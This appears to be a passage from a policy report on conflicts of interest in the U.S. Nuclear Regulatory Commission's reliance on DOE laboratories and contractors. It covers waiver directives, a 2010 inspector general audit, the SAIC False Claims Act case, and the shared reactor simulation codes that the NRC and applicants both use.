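Suppose the NRC wants Ridgeway, an invented laboratory, to check an estimate by the vendor Northbank, which uses a corrosion model that Ridgeway's engineers wrote. No other laboratory can do the essential tests, and the executive director approves a waiver. If outside experts see only the final report, they can check the calculations but can't find out what the tests Ridgeway chose not to run would have shown. Ridgeway might have picked temperatures at which its old model works well. It would be better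 for the experts to approve the test plan before testing starts. Ridgeway could then run the tests and hand over the raw data for someone else to compare with the model.

This arrangement works if the NRC lacks a test facility but can find independent people who understand the results. The 1998 study suggests that radiation damage might be such a case, since none of the firms had facilities for irradiated materials and a reviewer would not need them. Peer review is harder to arrange if independent experts are scarce. Neither of the two firms that responded on digital instruments and controls showed any research experience, so the NRC might have struggled to find either a qualified reviewer or a replacement for the laboratory.

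Finding a reviewer without a conflict can be difficult too. In the seven areas where every viable source had a potential conflict, the obvious peer reviewers would have been the same firms. The NRC might do best to choose reviewers whose clients have different interests from the laboratory's, such as an expert who usually works for a rival vendor. That person might be too critical, but would probably notice if the laboratory had been too lenient.

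### What changed between 2012 and 2017

The 2017 directive gave the NRC's central contracting staff a larger role in waivers. It also gave the commissioners less time to object.

| | 2012 directive | 2017 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies covered | DOE | DOE and other federal agencies that work for the NRC |
| The office's five answers | In writing | No express requirement to write them down before the formal request |
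| Competition advocate who concurs | Appointed by the director of the office that wants the work | Based in the central acquisition division |
| Contracting officer's concurrence | Not listed | Required |
| Time for the commissioners to respond | At least five working days before a decision | No minimum |
| Separate notice to the chairman | Required | Not listed |
| Where the NRC can move its project to eliminate a conflict | Another capable source, such as a DOE laboratory or commercial firm | Another DOE laboratory |

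The change of competition advocate was probably the most useful. Under the 2012 directive, the director who would sign the waiver request also appointed the advocate. That made it awkward for the advocate to object that the office hadn't looked hard enough for another source.

Dropping the five-day wait is harder to justify. The wait gave the commissioners a chance to ask questions before the NRC committed itself, and a week's delay would rarely matter to a laboratory project, which can last for years. The commissioners still learn what the executive director intends to do, but the directive no longer guarantees them time to respond.

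It is also unclear why the NRC dropped commercial firms from its list of ways to eliminate a conflict, since the 1998 study found outside sources in most areas.

Extending the procedure to other federal agencies created a legal problem. The 2005 amendment to section 170A allows the NRC to use only DOE and the operators of its facilities despite a conflict that the NRC can't mitigate. The 2012 directive stated this correctly, but the 2017 directive says the exception covers other agencies as well as DOE laboratories. To use another agency, the NRC would apparently have to meet the 1978 standard, which requires a finding about the national interest and conditions to mitigate the conflict. Officials who relied on the 2017 directive alone might approve a waiver that the statute does not allow.

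### The NRC's own research center

The NRC's most ambitious alternative to waivers was the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in Texas. It exists because the applicant for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada was DOE, the owner of the laboratories that normally advised the NRC. A waiver for every study would have left the whole review open to doubt, so the NRC needed experts who did not work for DOE.

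The center's agreements with the NRC restrict the work the center can do for others. In 1999, NRC staff concluded that these restrictions gave the center a very low potential for conflicts. The restrictions should therefore prevent most conflicts at the center, whereas the NRC has to screen the DOE laboratories for conflicts with every order.

By 1999, the NRC was using the center for more than waste disposal. The center helped with quality assurance and large fuel cycle facilities, including work related to regulating DOE's nuclear sites. It also worked on the engineered systems and barriers that protect the public from radioactive material.

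The center's charter limited what other work it could do. The NRC could sometimes give it such work under an exception in federal contracting rules that lets agencies preserve capabilities the country might need in an emergency, but NRC staff warned that they could not count on this. They discussed widening the charter or hiring more experts at the NRC. Dedicated staff cost money even when the agency has little for them to do, and a center that can't take many outside clients has few other ways to keep them busy.

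A larger center would not have solved most of the problems that the 1998 study found. The staff said expansion could help in two areas, quality assurance and the construction of large fuel cycle facilities. Only the second was among the 11 areas without a viable, conflict-free commercial source. To take over research on radiation damage, the center would have needed access to facilities for handling irradiated materials, and many of those are at DOE laboratories.

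The center may also be biased. An organization that relies on the NRC for most of its work has little reason to favor a vendor or DOE, but it may hesitate to tell the NRC that one of its methods is wrong. This bias matters more when the center evaluates the NRC's rules or research than when it reviews an outsider's application.

The center lost its main purpose when the Yucca Mountain project stopped. DOE's funding of new commercial reactors now gives the NRC a similar conflict-of-interest problem, but the agency needs expertise in reactor physics, fuels and materials, which a center designed for nuclear waste may not have.

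## What the NRC's inspector general found in the laboratory files

The main evidence on how the NRC has applied its conflict rules to the laboratories is an audit that its Office of the Inspector General published on April 23, 2010. The auditors worked from March to December 2009, when a 2007 version of Management Directive 11.7 was in force. The audit covered more than conflicts of interest, examining whether the NRC had effective controls over how it placed and monitored work with DOE laboratories.

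The inspector general concluded that the NRC complied with section 170A and was consistent in assessing and resolving potential conflicts, both before and after it gave a laboratory the work. But the inspector general found problems in the other three areas it reported on, and one of those problems casts doubt on the NRC's waivers.

### The 37 files

The auditors drew a random sample of 37 agreement files, about 20 percent of the 186 agreements active on July 13, 2009. They checked whether each laboratory's proposal addressed conflicts and whether the NRC had resolved any conflict that came up. Conflicts had been addressed in 35 files. Six of those contained a potential conflict, and the paperwork showed that project managers had taken appropriate steps to resolve three and obtained waivers from the executive director for operations for the other three.

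The other two files were incomplete. One contained the NRC's standard request that the laboratory say whether it had a conflict, but no reply. The second lacked the laboratory's proposal, so the auditors couldn't assess conflicts.

Section 170A requires the NRC to obtain a disclosure before it enters an agreement, so a file with a question and no answer may be evidence of a violation or of bad filing. The inspector general described both files in a footnote and still concluded that the NRC complied. A more cautious conclusion would have been that the NRC complied in the files complete enough to check. None of the audit's seven recommendations dealt with conflicts.

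The audit also offers little evidence for the claim about conflicts that arise after an award. It does not separate the six potential conflicts into those the NRC found before the work started and those it found later, and it describes no case in which a laboratory took on a conflicting client partway through a project.

### What the sample implies for all 186 agreements

If the 37 files were typical, about 30 of the 186 agreements had a potential conflict and about 15 had a waiver. The sample is small, so the true numbers could be quite different. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals for a simple random sample of 37 of the 186 agreements.

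| What the file contained | Files in the sample | Estimate for all 186 | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A potential conflict | 6 | 30 | 14 to 56 |
| A waiver | 3 | 15 | 4 to 38 |
| No usable record on conflicts | 2 | 10 | 2 to 31 |

The estimated share of agreements with potential conflicts ranges from about one in 13 to almost one in three. If both incomplete files involved a conflict, the best estimate would rise from 30 to about 40.

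The audit gives no total for laboratory waivers, and the estimate is rough. The NRC could have counted them exactly, because one official signs them all. In 1999, commissioner Greta Dicus had asked the staff to keep track of them.

Three waivers among six potential conflicts is a high share, given that the NRC reserves waivers for extraordinary circumstances. But six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the NRC's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to seven in eight.

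Every agreement also had the same chance of being selected, whatever its value or importance to safety. A sample of 37 would be expected to include about 24 agreements from the research office but only about two of the Office of New Reactors' 11 large agreements. Those 11 supported licensing reviews, where a laboratory's ties to a vendor matter most. The results therefore mostly describe how the NRC handled conflicts in research. An audit designed around conflicts would probably have examined all 11 new-reactor agreements.

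### Weak reasons for choosing a laboratory

The inspector general was much more critical of how the NRC justified using the laboratories. One of the 37 files contained two justifications, so the auditors reviewed 38. They judged 20 weak or inadequate because these did not effectively show why a DOE laboratory was better qualified than a commercial firm. They found no sign in 32 cases that the NRC had considered what commercial firms could do. (The audit gives this figure both as 32 of the 38 justifications and as 32 of the 37 files.) Many files named one of the directive's permitted reasons without supporting it.

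Some justifications were based on abilities that were not unique to the laboratory. One justification for having a laboratory examine a radioactive piece of a salvaged reactor vessel head was that the laboratory had a shielded workshop and could analyze metals. The auditors pointed out that private companies and nonprofit research organizations had these too. Another was that only one laboratory could survey the latest instrument and control technology, a task the auditors thought many organizations could have done. Others were based on the need for proprietary information, although companies routinely share it under confidentiality agreements.

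To test the claims of uniqueness, the auditors showed executives of a private research organization 18 types of work that the NRC had given to laboratories for their "unique abilities". The executives were confident that their organization could do 12 of them, including support for certifying new reactor designs, a database of radioactive releases from power plants, and thermal analysis of spent fuel casks, for which their answer was a "strong yes".

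The auditors acknowledged that the executives' confidence did not prove the organization could meet the NRC's needs, and the executives had an obvious interest in saying it could. A bigger gap for section 170A is that the auditors asked about facilities, experience and expertise but apparently not about clients. The executives cited work for a private spent fuel storage facility to support one of their answers. Like many of the firms in the NRC's 1998 market study, this organization could have had conflicts of its own. The interview is therefore decent evidence that the laboratories were not the only capable sources, but it does almost nothing to show that the NRC could have found advisers without conflicts.

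The contracting division and a committee drawn from several offices reviewed the justifications for agreements above $1 million. The other 146 of the 186 agreements received no independent review before award. A competition advocate reviewed each office's justifications, but the advocate belonged to the office that wanted the work.

### Why this matters for waivers

The inspector general treated the weak justifications mainly as a cost problem, because the NRC might have been paying more than it needed to. Weak justifications also matter for conflicts of interest, because the NRC can waive a laboratory's conflict only if the expertise does not exist elsewhere, and a justification often includes nearly the same claim. If an office routinely calls a laboratory unique without checking, its waiver requests may contain the same unchecked claim.

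The audit does not report whether the three files with waivers had good justifications. If their justifications were no better than those in the other files, the chance that at least one was weak would be about 90 percent. The actual chance is probably lower, because the NRC's lawyers and a senior executive must agree to a waiver and might demand better reasons. But the auditors recorded only that the executive director had signed the waivers, and did not say whether they had checked that no other source could do the work.

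A weak justification can do harm even when nobody asks for a waiver. The NRC can often avoid a laboratory's conflict most easily by sending the job to someone else, but an office that has never looked for other sources won't know whom to ask.

### What the auditors could not have seen

The auditors found 35 of 37 files complete, which is a good result for whether NRC staff had followed the procedure and kept the paperwork. The auditors' method was much better suited to checking this than to finding conflicts that a laboratory had left out.

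In 29 of the 37 files, the laboratory's proposal addressed conflicts of interest and the auditors identified none. Some of those laboratories presumably had nothing to disclose, but a file would have looked the same if the laboratory had forgotten its work for a reactor vendor or decided that the work was in a different technical area. In describing the method, the inspector general lists interviews with NRC staff and with the DOE inspector general's audit office, but doesn't mention interviewing laboratory staff or comparing the disclosures with the laboratories' actual clients.

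The auditors could have run a stronger test by asking DOE, for each of the 29 files, for the laboratory's contracts in the same field over the previous five years and looking for clients missing from the disclosure. Commercial secrecy might have limited what DOE could share, but even a few comparisons would have given the first independent measure of how honest and complete the disclosures were.

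The audit also did not test whether any advice was biased. That would have required specialists to judge the assumptions in the laboratories' technical reports, preferably without knowing which laboratory had a conflict. The five-member audit team, which included a technical advisor and a summer intern, could hardly have done this across fields ranging from weld cracking to the transport of radioactive material.

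DOE also requires the laboratories to audit themselves, and its inspector general oversees that work. The NRC had never received the results because its memorandum with DOE did not provide for it. The NRC inspector general's auditors read eight DOE reports covering parts of fiscal years 2004 through 2007, which identified $11.1 million in questioned and unresolved costs at the laboratories. Of that, $8.4 million was still outstanding. The auditors couldn't tell how much of this involved NRC work. Cost audits would not normally reveal a biased analysis, but the NRC was paying the laboratories without seeing basic checks on their bills, so it is unlikely to have known much about their other customers.

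### What the NRC changed

NRC managers agreed with the findings at a meeting in March 2010. By February 16, 2012, the NRC Office of the Inspector General had closed all seven recommendations, according to its *Status of Recommendations* (2012).

| What the inspector general recommended | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Require offices to research commercial sources and record the results | The NRC added this to the directive in January 2012 |
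| Stress that offices must fully document why they chose a laboratory | The NRC added this to the directive in January 2012 |
| Have the contracting division review justifications | The division reviewed those that met certain criteria; each office's own advocate reviewed the rest |
| Issue interim guidance on these three points | Closed before February 2012 |
| Set milestones for better market research | Closed before February 2012 |
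| Start efforts with DOE to get timely audits of the laboratories | Closed before February 2012 |
| Give the Office of International Programs written authority to place laboratory work, which it had lacked since 2007 | The NRC granted the authority in April 2011 |

The NRC only partly met the third recommendation. The inspector general had wanted someone outside the office to look at every justification, including those for agreements below $1 million. The NRC instead let the contracting division review a selection, and the inspector general accepted this. The NRC closed the gap in 2017 by making contracting officers responsible for approving every justification.

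The sixth recommendation was easy to close because the NRC only had to "initiate efforts" to update the memorandum with DOE. The 2012 and 2017 versions of the directive still rely on the 1998 memorandum, so the efforts apparently did not produce a new one.

The inspector general closed the two recommendations about market research and documentation 17 days after the NRC issued the revised directive. That was enough time to confirm the new wording, but not to find out whether project managers were writing better justifications. The 2012 directive required the NRC's contracting division to review justifications in a random set of files every year. The 2017 directive has the division audit files "as necessary", with no minimum.

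### Later work by the inspector general

The inspector general appears to have published no audit or investigation of laboratory conflicts after 2010. A further audit of laboratory agreements was planned for fiscal 2010, but it was to examine how the NRC closes them out when the work ends. Both later versions of the directive say that the inspector general "periodically audits" the NRC's management of laboratory agreements, but they don't specify how often.

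The most recent reports suggest that the subject is not a priority. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers April through September 2025, lists nine audits and evaluations of the NRC. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the next six months, lists two more and seven in progress. None of these concerns the laboratories, and neither do any of the investigations that the two reports summarize, although the reports summarize only about half of the 30 NRC investigations the office completed in those twelve months.

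A lack of investigations is weak evidence that there was nothing to investigate, because many of the inspector general's cases start with a complaint and laboratory agreements usually have no rival bidder to complain.

Two of the 2025 investigations involved ordinary contracts but still bear on how well the NRC can screen a laboratory. In the first, the inspector general found that contracting officers had not issued the letters that authorize project officers to oversee a contract, or had issued them months late. New project officers had to complete about eight hours of certification training but no on-the-job training. At the laboratories, people in the same role are the first to judge whether a conflict exists, a harder task than approving invoices.

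The second investigation began with a complaint that a contractor had steered NRC work to itself and billed the agency twice for the same hours. The inspector general did not substantiate either charge, but found that project officers had no practical way to learn which of a contractor's staff were also working on other NRC contracts. In response, the NRC required contractors to identify those people and report their hours on all the contracts every month. Project officers who could not see this overlap were even less likely to notice that a laboratory's engineers had started working for a vendor, and the new monthly reports would not help them notice because they cover only work for the NRC.

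## The SAIC case: an NRC contractor that did not disclose its clients

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was a commercial engineering and consulting company, but its case bears on the national laboratories because it tested the NRC's conflict rules in court. The inspector general's 2010 audit could not show whether a laboratory had left a client out of its disclosures. In the SAIC case, employees testified under oath about which clients they had known of, and a jury had to decide how much the omissions had cost the government.

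### The contracts and the clients

Nuclear sites produce a lot of scrap metal and concrete with little or no radioactivity. In 1986 and 1990 the NRC adopted policies that would have let owners release some of it without further controls. The public objected, and Congress revoked both policies in October 1992. Two months earlier, the NRC had hired SAIC to help it prepare a rule on recycling and reusing such material. *Comments of Public Citizen and Nuclear Information & Resource Service* (Hauter and D'Arrigo, 1999), a filing by two groups that opposed the recycling, reported that repeated amendments raised the contract's value from $1.23 million to $2.63 million.

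SAIC reviewed the literature, wrote a paper on the NRC's regulatory options, and prepared a draft report, NUREG-1640, which estimated how much radiation a person might receive from recycled steel, copper, aluminum and concrete. In 1999 the NRC gave SAIC a second contract to continue the work, including estimates of costs and of doses to whole populations.

Under both contracts, SAIC promised to turn down work that might create a conflict and to report any conflict it discovered. It certified that it had none when it signed, and again each time the two sides modified the 1992 contract. But by then it had taken on clients with a stake in recycling. In 1997 DOE hired British Nuclear Fuels to clean out three buildings at its Oak Ridge site, under a contract worth about $250 million, and British Nuclear Fuels hired SAIC as a subcontractor. The project could have recycled as much as 127,000 tons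 of radioactive metal. DOE's project manager said in an affidavit that the right to recycle metal was the project's "cornerstone" because the schedule and costs depended on it.

SAIC's part of the Oak Ridge project included regulatory compliance, so it was advising the NRC on how much radioactivity recycled metal could safely contain while helping a client whose budget depended on selling such metal. In 1999 SAIC also worked for Bechtel Jacobs, another DOE contractor at Oak Ridge, estimating radiation doses and weighing the costs and benefits of recycling. The government alleged that an SAIC employee had pasted material from a report for the NRC into one for Bechtel Jacobs, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Tatel, 2010).

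### Who noticed

At an open NRC meeting in October 1999, a member of the public accused SAIC of doing work for other companies that conflicted with its work for the NRC. When the NRC asked about its other recycling work, SAIC disclosed its contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs. The NRC concluded that SAIC had put itself in potentially conflicting roles without proper disclosure, and had ordered it to stop work by the time Hauter and D'Arrigo filed their comments on December 22. Hauter and D'Arrigo had details of SAIC's agreement with British Nuclear Fuels because a union had obtained the agreement from SAIC during a lawsuit over the Oak Ridge project.

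Outsiders therefore deserve the credit for exposing the conflict. The NRC acted quickly once someone told it about SAIC's relationship with British Nuclear Fuels, but it had missed that relationship even though it was public. As Hauter and D'Arrigo pointed out, DOE had announced in October 1996 that SAIC was part of the British Nuclear Fuels team. The NRC was still amending SAIC's contract two years later, when a search of DOE's press releases would have shown the connection.

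Alex Murray, an SAIC employee, testified that he had been concerned about a potential conflict between the Oak Ridge and NRC work and had told a colleague on the Oak Ridge project. His warning evidently never reached the NRC. SAIC had a company-wide system for finding conflicts, but in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, the trial judge (Roberts, 2009) cited testimony that the system left out some business relationships, described some work incompletely, and lacked key words needed for searches. Another employee had made statements to the government about conflicts without seeing documents that may have been relevant.

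These omissions went undetected despite a fairly strict form. Until 1999, the NRC required bidders to submit a certification about conflicts of interest, which involved a high-level review inside the bidder's organization. That September, a month before the public accusation, a notice in the Federal Register (1999) downgraded the certification to a "representation," which removed a step at which a senior manager might have compared the company's NRC work with its work for other clients.

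### What happened to the report and the rule

The NRC and SAIC ended the second contract on March 17, 2000. Neither paid the other to settle, but SAIC gave up $120,000 that it had already billed, according to *Control of Solid Materials* (Travers, 2000). The NRC had to abandon its plan to finish the technical work by August 2001.

Hauter and D'Arrigo wanted the NRC to discard everything SAIC had written. Instead, the NRC commissioned an independent peer review of the work. In July 2001 it also hired another firm, SC&A, for an estimated $298,000 to analyze doses to individuals, deal with the public's comments on NUREG-1640, and prepare the report for publication.

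Two NRC officials named in the SC&A contract, Robert Meck and Mary Mace, later testified in the SAIC case. Meck, who managed the project, said SAIC's work was "the opposite of a conflict" because it was transparent and its results were fairly conservative. Mace, the contracting officer, said she would not have awarded SAIC either contract if she had known about its clients. Both could be right, since SAIC could have done good work despite having a conflict.

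The NRC never published the proposed rule. Travers advised the commissioners to put off the decision. They agreed in August 2000 and approved a study by the National Academy of Sciences (Vietti-Cook 2000, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC dropped the idea in 2005.

SAIC's conflict contributed to the rule's failure, but the rule might well have failed anyway. Cheryl Trottier, an NRC employee who oversaw SAIC's work, testified that the agency couldn't use that work as the technical basis for a rule, as planned, because of the conflicts and the public distrust they caused. But the NRC had also received more than 800 comment letters, and metal and cement companies feared that customers would refuse to buy products that might be radioactive. Many citizen groups had boycotted the public meetings from the start because they thought the NRC had already made up its mind.

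### How an accurate invoice can be fraudulent

The government sued SAIC in 2004 for breach of the 1992 contract and for violating the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The False Claims Act case was difficult because SAIC's invoices accurately listed work it had done, and the NRC's payment forms had no questions about conflicts.

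Under a theory called implied certification, the government argued that SAIC's requests for payment implied it had met the important terms of its contract, including those on conflicts of interest. In July 2008 a jury agreed and found 60 false claims and 17 false statements.

| Part of the 2008 judgment | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Government's loss from false claims, as the jury found it | $1,973,840 |
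| The same loss, tripled | $5,921,519 |
| Penalties, equal to $7,500 for each of the 77 violations | $577,500 |
| Damages for breach of the 1992 contract | $78 |
| Total judgment (tripled loss, penalties and contract damages) | $6,499,097 |

The jury received different instructions for the two kinds of damages, which helps explain why the $78 in contract damages was so much smaller than the other figures. For the fraud claims, the judge told jurors to ignore any value the NRC had received from SAIC's work, so they counted every dollar paid on the false claims as a loss. For the contract claim, they had to work out how much worse off the breach had left the government, and they apparently decided the difference was very small.

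SAIC appealed, arguing that its claims could be false only if the contract expressly made payment depend on following the conflict rules. Tatel rejected this argument with the example of a company that agrees to supply 91-octane gasoline, knowingly delivers 87-octane, and sends invoices that list only the number of gallons. Those invoices are false if the octane rating was a material part of the deal, even though neither the contract nor the invoices tie payment to it. The NRC had likewise paid for advice free of conflicts.

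The appeals court limited this theory. The broken promise must have mattered to the government's decision to pay, and the contractor must have known both that it was breaking the promise and that the promise mattered. Otherwise, the government could turn a breach of any minor clause into fraud. The court upheld the contract verdict but threw out the fraud judgment because the trial judge had given the jury wrong instructions about what a company knows. It also ruled that a new jury would have to consider the value of SAIC's work to the NRC.

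Gibson Dunn (2010), the law firm that argued SAIC's appeal, called the decision "a sharp rebuke" of several of the government's theories. That is fair on knowledge and damages. But SAIC lost on the point most useful to the NRC, which is that a contractor can commit fraud by hiding a conflict even if its invoices are accurate.

### What a large organization knows

The trial judge had told jurors to treat the "collective pool" of everything SAIC's employees knew as the company's knowledge. Suppose an engineer knew about the British Nuclear Fuels project but had never seen the NRC contract, while a contracts manager knew the NRC's conflict rules but had never heard of the project. Under the instruction, a jury could find that SAIC knowingly lied even though nobody there knew there was anything to disclose.

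The appeals court ruled that the False Claims Act doesn't apply that broadly. The law covers people who know a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth, but not people who are merely careless. Two employees who fail to talk to each other may only be careless.

When the case returned to the trial court, Roberts (2013) ruled in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* that to prove actual knowledge, the government had to identify at least one employee who knew both that SAIC was breaking its conflict promises and that those promises affected payment. The government named 13 employees, but Roberts found enough evidence about only one, Michael McKenzie-Carter, a scientist who had worked on both NRC contracts, and only for 1999. McKenzie-Carter said he had considered the Bechtel Jacobs work and concluded that it created no conflict,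 but a jury could have disbelieved him. Murray, who had warned about Oak Ridge, didn't qualify because the government had no evidence that he knew the NRC contracts contained conflict clauses.

The appeals court said that a company whose structure prevents it from learning the facts may be acting recklessly or with deliberate ignorance, which answers the concern that this result rewards companies for keeping their staff uninformed. Roberts decided that the gaps in SAIC's conflict-checking system were enough to let a jury decide whether SAIC had acted that way. A large organization therefore has a legal reason to keep a good list of its clients, because a serious attempt to find conflicts is probably its best defense against a charge of recklessness. If it makes an honest effort and still misses a client, the government can probably sue only for breach of contract, and the jury in this case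 valued the breach at $78.

### SAIC's defense

The government eventually alleged five conflicts. SAIC had an answer to each, and in 2013 Roberts found enough support for those answers that a jury would have to decide the matter.

| SAIC's tie | Why the government objected | SAIC's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Nuclear Fuels | It held an NRC license, and SAIC's work for it involved recycling | Some of the work concerned a metal not used at NRC-regulated sites, and SAIC had no financial stake in recycling |
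| Bechtel Jacobs | SAIC did similar dose and cost-benefit studies for it and the NRC | The studies were alike because the industry uses common methods and DOE and the NRC had the same release limits |
| Association of Radioactive Metal Recyclers | An SAIC vice president served on its board while it pushed for a national recycling standard, and also worked on the 1999 NRC contract | SAIC was never a member, and the association was nearly defunct by 1999 |
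| Alaron Corporation | SAIC pursued recycling work with this NRC-regulated company | Alaron never won the contract, which was for a DOE facility |
| Plasma Hearth Process | SAIC was developing this waste treatment, which the NRC would have regulated | It never got past the planning stage and was mainly for DOE's waste |

SAIC's broadest argument was that the NRC doesn't license contractors' work for DOE at DOE sites. NRC officials had said so at public meetings, so SAIC claimed that it had reasonably seen no conflict between its DOE and NRC work. Tatel accepted that some evidence suggested an honest mistake. But the disclosure rule depends on whether the NRC regulates the client, and SAIC didn't dispute that the NRC regulated British Nuclear Fuels. Several SAIC employees also knew that the Oak Ridge metal would come under NRC rules once it entered general commerce.

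SAIC's defense of the quality of its work was also reasonable. NRC reviewers had praised the work, and the agency kept using it after learning about SAIC's undisclosed clients. None of the three rulings found that a number in SAIC's reports was wrong or slanted. The claim that SAIC had no financial stake is less convincing. Its pay may not have depended on metal sales, but its client's project did, and the government had evidence that SAIC wanted more work from that client.

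SAIC's defense is much stronger against a charge of fraud than against a charge of failing to disclose. If SAIC had written to the NRC's contracting officer in 1997 to describe the Oak Ridge project and explain why it saw no conflict, it would have met its duty to disclose that work even if the NRC disagreed.

### Whether the penalty deters

In 2014 SAIC, by then called Leidos, agreed to pay $1.5 million, and the case never reached a second trial. The Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* states that the fraud claims remained allegations, with no finding of liability. Officials from the department and the NRC promised that such contractors "will be held accountable".

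The settlement was less than a quarter of the 2008 judgment and less than the NRC had paid on the invoices that the jury found false. It came 15 years after the accusation at the public meeting. Hauter and D'Arrigo reported that SAIC and its subsidiaries had earned $62.7 million in a single quarter of 1999, so the settlement equaled a little over two days of earnings at that rate. SAIC also paid for ten years of litigation, which may have cost it more than the settlement.

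Losing future contracts should be a bigger threat than a settlement, since a separate NRC contract had paid SAIC $14.2 million, more than nine times what it settled for. But after the NRC ended SAIC's recycling contract, DOE still hired the company early in 2001 to study the environmental effects of recycling DOE's own radioactive metal. Public Citizen's *Energy Department Drops Contract to Perform Environmental Impact Statement* (2001) reports that DOE canceled the job two days after citizen groups questioned it at a meeting.

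SAIC denied any conflict and said it had told DOE about its earlier DOE contracts and its history with the NRC, according to Recycling Today's *DOE cancels contract for study on radioactive scrap*. A DOE spokesman said both sides had agreed to end the contract to avoid any appearance of a conflict. If SAIC's account is right, outsiders had to step in again, this time because DOE officials had hired the company despite its disclosure.

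The case probably deters deliberate concealment, because a manager who knowingly hides a conflict now risks triple damages under a clear appeals court precedent. It does much less to discourage carelessness, since a contractor that overlooks a client is unlikely to be caught and will probably owe little if it is.

### Could the government sue a laboratory operator?

The False Claims Act can apply to the companies that run DOE sites. In *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), which both Tatel and Roberts discuss, a private citizen sued under the Act over undisclosed conflicts at the operator of DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Westinghouse argued that it was liable only if a single employee knew about both the wrongdoing and the duty to certify. The court rejected that rule because companies could escape liability by setting up separate offices that only signed certifications.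 But it refused to make Westinghouse repay everything the government had paid under the contract.

A case about a laboratory's advice to the NRC would be harder to win than the one against SAIC. SAIC made its promises and sent its invoices directly to the NRC. A laboratory operator's main contract is with DOE, and the NRC reimburses DOE, so the government would have to connect a false disclosure form to a particular claim for payment. It probably could, since the law covers almost any request for federal money, but the operator would have more to dispute.

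The government would also have to show that the conflict mattered. NRC contracting staff testified that they would not have paid SAIC if they had known about its clients. They might not be able to say that about a laboratory with the only suitable test facility, because the NRC could have granted it a waiver. The Justice Department might hesitate to sue a company that DOE relies on to run a laboratory, though a private citizen could bring the case, as in *Harrison*.

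The most basic obstacle is that the laboratory may not have broken any promise. SAIC was liable because it had agreed to report new conflicts, and its work with British Nuclear Fuels began years after it signed the 1992 contract. The conflict section of the NRC's standard terms for laboratories contains no such duty, so the government might not even have a breach-of-contract claim against a laboratory that did the same thing. The NRC could fix this by adding the reporting duty from SAIC's contract to its agreements with the laboratories.

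## Shared computer codes and reliance on DOE safety findings

A laboratory can influence a licensing decision even when the NRC hasn't hired it. NRC staff may check a new reactor with software that the laboratory wrote for DOE. They may also rely on a DOE safety review that the laboratory's engineers worked on. Neither requires an NRC contract with the laboratory, so the NRC's conflict rules may never apply.

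### How the NRC checks an applicant's calculations

Companies use large simulation programs, which nuclear engineers call codes, to predict what would happen in an accident, because no one can stage one in a full-size reactor. The company builds an input model, which describes its reactor's dimensions, materials, power and safety systems. The code then calculates how hot the fuel would get or how much radioactive material would escape. In a confirmatory analysis, the NRC does its own calculation and compares the results. If the NRC predicts a much higher temperature, its staff ask the company to explain the difference.

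The NRC says its staff use fuel codes to check whether a reactor's fuel stays within its design limits. These codes calculate the fuel's temperature, pressure and deformation, and the results become the starting conditions for other codes that simulate accidents. A mistake in a fuel code can therefore carry over into the accident analysis.

A confirmatory analysis is useful because separate calculations by the NRC and the company are unlikely to contain the same mistake. If both use the same computer code, however, a flaw in the code could cause the same error in both results, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct.

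### Codes on both sides of a review

Companies and the NRC have long used related codes for water-cooled reactors. NuScale's accident code, for example, descends from RELAP5, which Idaho wrote for the NRC. The NRC has since combined the capabilities of RELAP5 and three other codes in TRACE, so when it analyzes a reactor like NuScale's, its code may share some origins with the company's. Sandia develops two more codes for the NRC: MELCOR, which simulates severe accidents, and MACCS, which estimates the consequences of a radioactive release. According to the NRC, companies seeking to renew a plant's license also use MACCS in their environmental reports to evaluate ways to limit severe accidents.

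In these cases, companies mostly borrowed the NRC's codes. The NRC had paid for them and had decades to learn their weaknesses. For advanced reactors, the NRC is instead borrowing codes that DOE developed for its own programs.

In 2020 the NRC proposed the Comprehensive Reactor Analysis Bundle (CRAB), a set of codes for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. CRAB combines NRC codes with several from DOE's Nuclear Energy Advanced Modeling and Simulation program (NEAMS). NEAMS's *DOE and NRC collaborate on advanced reactor codes to accelerate regulatory review* lists six DOE tools that support this kind of safety analysis. Griffin simulates the chain reaction, Pronghorn and Nek5000 simulate coolant flow, BISON simulates the fuel, and SAM simulates the whole reactor system. The sixth, MOOSE, is a software framework that underlies most of the others. All six come mainly from two DOE laboratories,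 Idaho and Argonne.

NEAMS attributes the choice to the DOE codes' "unique capabilities" for these reactors. The NRC's older codes were developed around water-cooled plants, and building a new set would have meant paying again for software the government already had. It would probably also have delayed the first reviews.

Companies can use the same DOE codes. Kairos Power, which received NRC permits in 2023 and 2024 to build its Hermes test reactors in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adapted SAM and BISON for its own safety analysis. Idaho's Virtual Test Bed is a library of advanced reactor models that users can download, edit and rerun. *Virtual Test Bed (VTB)* (2024), a program review, lists faster safety evaluations among the library's purposes. If a company and the NRC both started from a model in the library, they would share the model's assumptions about the reactor as well as the code's equations.

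The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC once withheld, now advises the NRC. These codes were on the agenda when the committee briefed the NRC's commissioners in December 2019, and in March 2021 it wrote to the chairman about the staff's evaluations of them. The NRC's *ACRS 2024 Letter Reports* lists another letter, from May 2024, on how the codes for these reactors were being developed and validated. Furstenau (2021) answered the 2021 letter for the NRC's research office in *Review of Advanced Reactor Computer Code Evaluations*, which reported that staff had revised two volumes of their code strategy but did not discuss whether the NRC's calculations would be independent of an applicant's.

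### An error that both calculations share

Suppose the invented vendor Northbank wants to show that its molten-salt reactor stays safe if the pumps stop. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, and that heat has to escape through the vessel wall to the surrounding air. Once the temperature settles, a simple formula gives it:

vessel temperature = air temperature + heat ÷ (heat transfer coefficient × wall area)

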